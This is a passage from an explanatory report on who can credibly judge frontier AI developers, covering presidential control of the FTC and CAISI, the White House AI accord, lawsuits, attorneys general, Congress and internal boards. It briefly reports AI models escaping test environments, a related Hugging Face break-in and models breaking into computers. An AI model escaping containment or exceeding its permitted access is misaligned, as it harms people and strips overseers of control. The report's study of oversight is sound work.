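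In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of the three faults. He wrote in letters to them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. Slaughter won in a lower court, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*. On the same day it refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor* (2026) takes this as a sign that the central bank has a distinct constitutional status.

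The president can therefore fire the commissioners of the FTC, which has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, for any reason. Suppose a commissioner wanted to investigate a company whose chief executive was close to the president. Before the ruling, she could have finished her term even if the president objected, but now he could fire her the same day. That risk alone might lead her to drop the case, and outsiders couldn't tell whether she had dropped it out of fear or because she honestly thought it was weak.

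The ruling changed less for CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department and never had this protection. It faces more informal pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. It is unproven that the White House has muted any findings. The centre had already stopped publishing by August, when members of Congress began asking why, so the reported arrangement may not be the cause. But because the centre isn't publishing anything, outsiders can't compare its findings with what the White House lets it say.

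### A standards board instead of an agency

In September 2026 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a pause in AI development until a new cabinet agency was in place. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, proposed an office that could block a model's release. The Treasury favoured an AI version of FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers. The new body would report to a Treasury official.

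Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects that all three end with an official whom the president can fire. He wants an independent board to write a standard for frontier developers, and auditors to check whether each company meets it. His model is international accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write accounting standards, and the profession ran it for a quarter of a century. Then the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 a board wrote the standards, and its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require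 its standards.

This history supports Gadinis on independence. It gives less support to the idea that a board can do without government, since the club reformed only when a regulator threatened to ignore it, and its standards bind companies because states require them. According to Gadinis, every US agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. A president who disliked the board's AI standard could therefore tell American agencies not to enforce it, but he could not rewrite it or fire the people who wrote it, and other countries could go on requiring it.

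Gadinis, who has written a book on the subject, also argues that regulation tends to follow what companies already do. He says the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own system of rules, review and monitoring "almost intact". He sees this as evidence that companies can build good systems before the law requires them, but it could also be evidence that the companies wrote the law.

### Companies "policing each other"

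The administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
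2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The accord's structure is sensible, though *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies already followed several of its practices. Each company appoints its own outside auditor, so the accord does nothing about lenient auditors.

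The accord also has no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they are badly placed to do it. Google can't inspect OpenAI's monitoring logs, and if it accused OpenAI of breaking the accord, many people would discount the charge because it came from a rival. The companies also share an interest in avoiding new laws, which a public quarrel about safety would make more likely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments, so none of the three could accuse the others without inviting questions about itself.

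Trump justified not sending in government inspectors by saying that the models are "very complex" and hard for outsiders to get into. But METR's staff were already working inside Anthropic when he said this, and AISI had tested GPT-5.5 in the spring. Finding enough qualified people is difficult, but this is partly due to a lack of money, and the administration has a testing centre it could fund.

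Trump pointed to the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA for cases where AI does harm. He left out the FTC (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Five days later, he named the FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence among the leaders of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

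Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start, and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. In the meantime, the accord gives reporters and members of Congress grounds to ask each signatory who its outside auditor is and what the board committee has done with the auditor's reports.

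### Governments as customers

Governments also want things from the companies they judge. They buy AI, their armed forces and intelligence agencies use it, and they hope their own country's developers will beat foreign ones. One of the White House's stated aims for the new Force is "continued U.S. leadership". An official with that aim has a reason to play down a flaw in an American model, and perhaps to be hard on an American company that won't cooperate.

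The clearest example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits the company wanted to keep on military uses of its models. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which marks a supplier as a danger to military systems, and Anthropic went to court. Federal appeals judges in Washington refused to limit the designation temporarily, but kept the case to decide it on the merits.

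The government's own behaviour makes it hard to accept the label as a verdict that Anthropic is unsafe to rely on. By late April 2026, according to Transformer, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos model despite the designation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary, and Trump had said that a deal for military use was "possible" and that the company could be "of great use".

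A verdict that the government might withdraw in return for a better contract is weak evidence that Anthropic's models are dangerous. A more charitable reading is that different agencies run different risks, and a military commander may reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier that could object to a mission. But that is a judgment about whether Anthropic is a convenient supplier, and the public can learn very little from it about whether the company's models are safe.

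The opposite bias, toward leniency, may be more common and harder to see because it doesn't lead to lawsuits. A government that relies on a model for intelligence or cyber defence has a reason not to find fault with it. The director of national intelligence, who helps lead the Force, also oversees the agencies that use these models. An auditor that sells consulting to its client has the same conflict of interest, except that here the government is the buyer rather than the seller.

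European governments have similar interests. France's Mistral is one of Europe's few prominent AI developers. Two experts interviewed for a study of lobbying pointed to Cédric O, a former senior French official who helped found Mistral and then lobbied for an AI Act exemption that would have covered it.

### How companies influence their regulators

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture more strictly than most people who make the accusation. Capture requires a policy that goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Influence alone doesn't count, because officials need to hear from people who understand the technology.

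In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the US. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI at the time. He showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider |
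| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, formally and socially |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers and supply their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold information or release only flattering examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence press coverage, which influences officials |

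One example of agenda-setting was the claim that regulation would make the US lose an "arms race" with China. Another was the companies' own safety policies, which some interviewees feared would become the template for the law. Gadinis describes much the same process in Europe and approves of it. Whether Gadinis or the interviewees are right depends on how good the companies' rules were, and a regulator that has borrowed those rules will have trouble judging their quality.

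Information management matters most for a testing institute, which, like METR and Apollo, sees only what a company agrees to show.

Most interviewees did not think that AI companies had captured US policy, although many worried about how much influence the companies had. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. The more familiar theory, that big companies want strict rules to keep out smaller competitors, came up in only three interviews. Wei and colleagues point out that companies often allege capture when it suits them, so a start-up or investor who dismisses a safety law as a plot by the big developers deserves some suspicion too.

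The study doesn't measure how well any of these channels works. It counts what 17 sets of experts thought important, before any of the governments involved had enforced a law on general-purpose AI. The imbalance in resources has probably grown since. Technology companies reportedly spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, twice what the US testing centre gets in a year, though not all of that lobbying was about AI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request could reflect a sincere wish for a competent tester, a preference for a tester that can't give companies orders over a regulator that can, or both.

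### The case for elected judges

The best argument for letting government bodies judge AI companies is that those bodies answer to elected officials. METR does not, and neither would Gadinis's board. This matters most for political questions, such as how much danger the public should accept in return for a new model's benefits. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Slaughter* also rested partly on democratic accountability. According to the summary in Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies*, officials who exercise executive power must remain accountable to the president, whom voters can replace. On this view, a commissioner whom the president cannot fire is a problem even if she is honest.

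Voters can also correct a government's mistakes but not a private evaluator's, and courts can overrule an official who breaks the law. The ruling on Lisa Cook shows that courts still sometimes decide against a president.

But these corrections are slow. Slaughter waited fifteen months for a final ruling, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. Voters also have to know what went wrong, so an elected government that stops its testing centre from publishing weakens its best argument, which is that voters can hold it to account. And an election decides dozens of issues at once, so a voter who is angry about AI safety may still vote for the president's party because of taxes.

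The democratic argument therefore supports giving governments the final decision on what companies may do, but it doesn't require politicians to control the evidence. A government could let its testers publish their findings without approval while its elected leaders decide how to respond. Britain currently comes closer to this than the US, since AISI published its finding on GPT-5.5 and left the release decision to others, although OpenAI's managers made that decision rather than elected leaders.

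Having several governments judge the same companies also helps. An American president can replace the head of CAISI, but not the staff of Britain's AISI or the EU's AI Office. European officials may be tempted to treat American developers harshly to help their own. If so, their approval of an American model would be more convincing than approval from Washington.

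## What can courts, attorneys general and legislatures force into the open?

An invited evaluator sees what a frontier developer agrees to show it, but someone who sues the developer in a US court can demand relevant documents before trial, including damaging ones, through a process called discovery. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath, and they can subpoena people who aren't part of the case, which legally requires them to produce evidence or testify. A witness who knowingly lies about something important commits perjury and can go to prison. If a company destroys evidence, the judge can fine it or, in serious cases, let the jury assume that the evidence was unfavourable.

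A plaintiff's lawyer chooses which witnesses to question, while Apollo Research's team at OpenAI can speak freely only to approved staff. Witnesses in a lawsuit can't refuse to answer just because the truth would embarrass their employer. In cross-examination, the lawyer can confront a witness with an email the witness wrote years earlier, whereas an evaluator who has never seen the email would have to trust the answer.

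The public sees much less than the lawyers do. A company can usually withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and it can object to demands that are irrelevant or too burdensome. It may have to produce trade secrets, but a judge can forbid the other side from sharing them. Most documents become public only if someone files them in court or shows them at trial, and the judge can seal even those. Managers who expect lawsuits may also put less in writing.

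| Who can compel evidence | What the inquiry must concern | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| A party to a lawsuit | The claims and defences in the case | Court filings and trial evidence that the judge hasn't sealed |
| State attorneys general | State law, including consumer protection and charity law | Little before a lawsuit or settlement |
| Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive practices, and unfair competition | Little before a complaint or settlement |
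| Congressional committees | Subjects on which Congress could pass laws | Hearings, and whatever documents the committee releases |

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned the charity into a business for their own benefit. His main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means misusing assets given for a charitable purpose. Capital Brief reported that he wanted the court to remove both men, undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and award more than $180 billion. The Decoder (2026) put the sum at $134 billion.

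The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

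The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit and never reached Musk's allegations, as The Decoder notes. They neither cleared Altman and Brockman nor found that the two had stolen the charity, although Musk claimed afterwards that the only open question was when they had done so. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that the evidence of breach was "quite strong", but no court has tested that claim.

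Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His chances look poor, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and, as Fortune (2026) reported, the judge thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. If he won, the most likely result would be another trial.

The case revealed much more than the court decided. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice. He said its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls this encouraging but points out that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee acted. A safety investigator would have asked about this,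 but the committee's decisions were a side issue in the trial.

Some of the most revealing evidence came out before the trial. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in a 2025 deposition that he had written the company's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Discovery also produced private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017, a kind of record that evaluators are unlikely to get just by asking. In them, he worried that if OpenAI said it was committed to being a nonprofit and became a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie".

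Musk obtained this evidence, and his company xAI competes with OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a rival, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. A diary entry is no less authentic because a rival obtained it, but a rival has a reason to quote it selectively, and OpenAI complained that Musk had done so. A trial partly corrects for this because the other side can show the jury the rest of the document.

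### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors if they misuse its assets, so American states mainly rely on their attorneys general to do it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit everyone, so those people are "all of humanity", in the words of WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had a similar claim to review the recapitalization plan because OpenAI is based there.

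OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis. Critics petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". By October 2025, OpenAI had a revised plan under which the nonprofit would keep control, and neither attorney general opposed it.

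In return, they obtained 20 concessions. When the new for-profit company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit alone appoints those directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can require the company to halt a model's release. OpenAI must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. Delaware gets advance notice of major governance changes, according to Mondaq.

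The concessions have several weak points. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported critics' concern that the nonprofit's control would be only nominal. Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director, besides Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026, with about a month left, that OpenAI had not named one. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, which makes the most important promise hard to check.

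OpenAI's concessions to California are in a signed memorandum, and those to Delaware are in a statement of no objection. Neither document is a court order, so breaking a promise would not automatically put OpenAI in contempt of court. An attorney general would have to sue under the agreements or general charity law and ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply.

The attorneys general had more leverage before the restructuring, when they could threaten to block a deal that OpenAI wanted. Undoing the restructuring now would disrupt the company and its investors, and could endanger the nonprofit's stake, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. The attorneys general could more credibly threaten to sue over one narrow promise, such as the missing director.

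Neither attorney general takes a fee from OpenAI, but both of their states have some reason to avoid driving the company away. Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, and California benefits from having OpenAI's headquarters. The concessions suggest that this incentive didn't make state officials passive, though it may have made them readier to compromise.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

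The FTC can investigate without waiting for someone to sue. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

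If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. If a company told customers that it monitored all its agents, then switched the monitoring off, the FTC could compare the promise with the logs. If the company had made no such promise, the FTC would probably have to prove unfairness,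 which means showing who was injured and weighing the injury against the benefits.

This makes the FTC better at judging what companies tell customers than whether they take too much risk. A company that openly announced a dangerous experiment might deceive nobody. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks that order.

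The investigation is not public. The evidence may come out if the FTC files a complaint, but if it closes the investigation quietly, outsiders would learn little. The FTC can also use a separate power to collect information for a market study, as it did with makers of AI chatbots in 2025. Such studies generally end in a report, but this can take years (Claims Journal, 2025).

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has already said that AI firms were trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. He also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and the president can now dismiss him at will. Anthropic, which has fought the administration in court, warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate scrutiny. The FTC sent its demand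 for testimony on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors.

The timing may be a coincidence, and OpenAI received the same kind of document demand as Anthropic. Even if politics influenced the FTC's choice of target, its evidence could be sound, because a memo that proves a company misled its customers does so no matter why the FTC asked for it. A decision to drop a case deserves more suspicion, because the public would not see the evidence behind it.

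### What Congress can ask

A congressional committee can ask about almost any subject on which Congress might legislate, even without suspecting that a company broke the law. It could ask Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's report, or ask OpenAI how it divides its computing power between safety and new capabilities. It can hold public hearings and publish documents that a company considers confidential. Lying to a committee's investigators can be a crime.

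Many congressional inquiries begin with a request that has no legal force. In November 2025, for example, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify after Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in a spying campaign. OpenAI could refuse to answer two members' questions about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in because individual members can't issue subpoenas. Committees can issue them, usually with the support of the chair or a majority.

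Even then, enforcement is slow. Congress can hold an unwilling witness in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. A committee can also go to court, though the case may outlast the two-year Congress that began it. Democrats won the November midterms, so new chairs will control the subpoenas from January 2027. Congress's main power is to change the law, since it can't convict a company or award damages to its victims.

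Members also have political reasons to investigate, so five minutes of questioning may produce a campaign clip but no useful answer. Committee staff can learn more in long private interviews, especially if they get the documents first.

### Where legal inquiries fall short

Most judges are generalists. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that a federal judge hearing music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the AI outputs in dispute. The subject may have been hard, the lawyers evasive, or both. The parties' own experts may not help much, since they tend to favour the side that hired them. Federal and California state judges can appoint a neutral expert but seldom do. They would also struggle to find an AI expert with no ties to the companies.

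Legal cases move slowly compared with AI development. Musk's case took about two years to reach a verdict, which addressed only whether he had sued in time. Judges can issue temporary orders while a case continues, but even these take time. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked for an order barring the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

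A lawsuit can change a company's conduct before any ruling. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. But on the day of the request, it also announced it was halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done poorly in safety tests. Florida's request may therefore have contributed little to the pause.

Settlements often end an inquiry just before its most informative stage. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had pirated their books to train Claude, as Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports. Settling spared the authors the risk of losing, but it also meant there was no public trial. A settlement can still make evidence public if the plaintiffs insist on it. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with tobacco companies, for instance, required the companies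 to release millions of internal documents, which researchers still use.

Most state attorneys general are elected, and suing an unpopular company can help them politically. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and other states are investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators include Republicans in Alabama and Montana as well as a Democrat in California, so party loyalty probably doesn't explain the investigations. But officials in both parties could gain from attacking OpenAI, which is a good reason to wait for the evidence before believing a complaint.

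In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that officials who ask why an AI agent misbehaved make it easier for the company to claim that nobody could have foreseen the misbehavior. They want investigators to start with what managers knew and decided. Discovery is well suited to this because managers' decisions leave a record in emails and minutes. But a court can judge those decisions only against existing law, under which a reckless decision may be legal.

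### A lawsuit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

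- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AI that is broadly as smart as humans)
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or enjoyment of the community.

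The nonprofits first have to show legal standing, the right to bring the case. California requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property, so fear of a future catastrophe isn't enough. Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms threatened by AI. That argument has a reasonable chance, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Federal courts have become much stricter about such claims. State attorneys general avoid the problem because the law lets them sue on the public's behalf.

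Much of the complaint's force comes from statements by the companies' own leaders. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". A chief executive's warning about his own product is more believable than a rival's warning about it, though Ferguson would reply that such warnings can also serve the companies' interests. The estimate is a forecast about AI in general, so a judge can't use it to determine how much danger any one company's next model would add.

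The five practices would also require very different decisions from a court. Judges regularly decide whether a company is responsible for breaking into someone's computer and how to prevent a repeat. Whether anyone should build superintelligence is a political question, and the answer depends partly on what other countries would do if American companies stopped. A judge hears only from the parties and can bind only the companies before the court, and voters can't easily replace a judge who gets the answer wrong. The court would also have to define "frontier" and keep the definition current for as long as the order lasted.

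The nonprofits can reply that California's legislature wrote the law broadly so that courts could stop harmful practices that no statute had named. Courts have also long closed dangerous businesses as nuisances without waiting for a new law. The nonprofits could add that if Congress won't act, a judge who refuses to decide leaves the decision to the companies. This argument is strongest for harms that have already happened and weaker for a ban on a whole line of research, because Congress's failure to pass a law doesn't give its powers to a court in San Francisco.

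According to Bot Mutiny, a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. One court could therefore consider whether the companies must stop while another considers whether they were allowed to slow down together, though neither would be responsible for deciding how fast AI should advance.

A judge who rejects the freeze could still grant something useful, such as an order barring a company from testing hacking agents unless it monitors them and isolates them from the internet. Even if the nonprofits lost, the public could learn what managers knew about earlier escapes, provided the case lasted long enough for the nonprofits to obtain the documents and use them in open court.

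## Can a company's own trustees, board or staff judge it?

A frontier developer's directors could request documents today that the nonprofits suing in San Francisco may wait years to get, and some engineer at the company already has them. Insiders know which warnings reached managers and how the managers replied. But the company pays their salaries, decides what the board sees and can often remove them.

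Companies have tried several ways to make insiders less dependent. They can bar overseers from owning shares, so that overseers don't lose money when a verdict hurts the company financially. They can put the overseers' budget in a separate trust. Fixed terms protect overseers from dismissal after an unwelcome decision, though those who hope for a second term still have a reason to please whoever grants it. The strongest measure is to let overseers appoint directors, because directors have to listen to people who can replace them.

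| Body | Who appoints its members | Money | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | Nothing directly, but it elects and can remove directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The company must supply the Foundation's staff and resources | Model releases |
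| Meta's Oversight Board | The board chooses new members and its trustees appoint them | A trust that Meta fills | Meta's decisions on individual posts |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public mission against shareholders' profits. It has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust to that structure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees should be able to elect a majority of the board by 2027.

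The Trust cannot veto a model's release. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model might be out by then. The rule against a financial stake applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect, who make the decisions.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more basic objection that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic has not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders dislike. Anthropic answers that overriding the trustees takes a large supermajority, and that an untried design needs a failsafe. That is reasonable, but it means the Trust is still safer if it avoids displeasing the largest stockholders.

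Anthropic's move to sell shares to the public could make a shareholder supermajority harder to assemble, since thousands of scattered shareholders are harder to organise than a few large investors. That depends on the supermajority rule surviving and the votes being scattered in practice. A company that lists in the US must also file its charter publicly, which should reduce the secrecy the post complained of. But the share price will put daily pressure on the directors, and Delaware law will make them easier to sue. Shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares to sue its directors for failing to balance profit and mission, while $2 million worth is enough once the company is listed. Users and bystanders can't bring such a case, so most of the new pressure will come from shareholders.

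The Trust is best known for its appointments, such as adding Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board in 2025. METR, rather than the Trust, pointed out that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a more reassuring account of the company's research speedup than the private version did. The trustees may have objected in private, but that wouldn't help the public judge the company.

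### The board that fired Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which then controlled the whole company, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, and three of those four came from outside the company and held no shares in it. On paper, they had more power over the company and less to gain from it than most corporate overseers do.

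Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. The dismissal had put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many of these employees stood to make money from it. Altman came back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

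The directors had published almost no evidence, so staff and investors had to choose between an unexplained accusation and a chief executive most of them liked. The public learned of Sutskever's long memo about Altman, which might have changed some minds, only through Musk's lawsuit. The board had also had poor access to information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

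The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Directors who joined after the crisis oversaw the review, and outsiders can't judge how well it was done without the full report, so whether the board was right about Altman remains unsettled. The episode does show that directors with no financial stake can still lose to staff and investors who have one.

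### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, weeks after dismantling the team that worked on the long-term dangers of AI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that team, left complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman led the new committee and that its job was to make recommendations. Several other executives, including the chief scientist, also sat on it, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024), so in its original form the committee was management reviewing its own work.

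Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation since the restructuring that the attorneys general negotiated, and it can halt a release. The two delays Kolter described in court are the best evidence that it uses this power, because a delay costs the company money.

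Its independence is weaker than the structure suggests. Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, worth close to $200 billion. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned to give away in a year. The directors wouldn't lose that money personally, but they would have less to spend on curing diseases and their other causes. Not For Private Gain adds that two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website.

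The committee's members are part-time, and the company has to supply the nonprofit's staff free of charge, so the Foundation relies on the company for help in judging the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the committee. Still, his description leaves out the nonprofit's most important power, which is to stop the company.

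Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI told the committee about the earlier escapes that led up to the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026 the company split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* says this is the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart and that the company hasn't said who made the decision. The public should know the committee's reasons if it approved the split, but if nobody asked it, its remit is narrower than it sounds.

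### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has the longest record of the three. It began hearing cases in 2020 and reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board and added $150 million in 2022. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees may not remove a member because of a decision about content. Meta can't take the money back, but it decides whether to add more when the money runs out.

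Meta must obey its Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's policy recommendations. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video it had left up, in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

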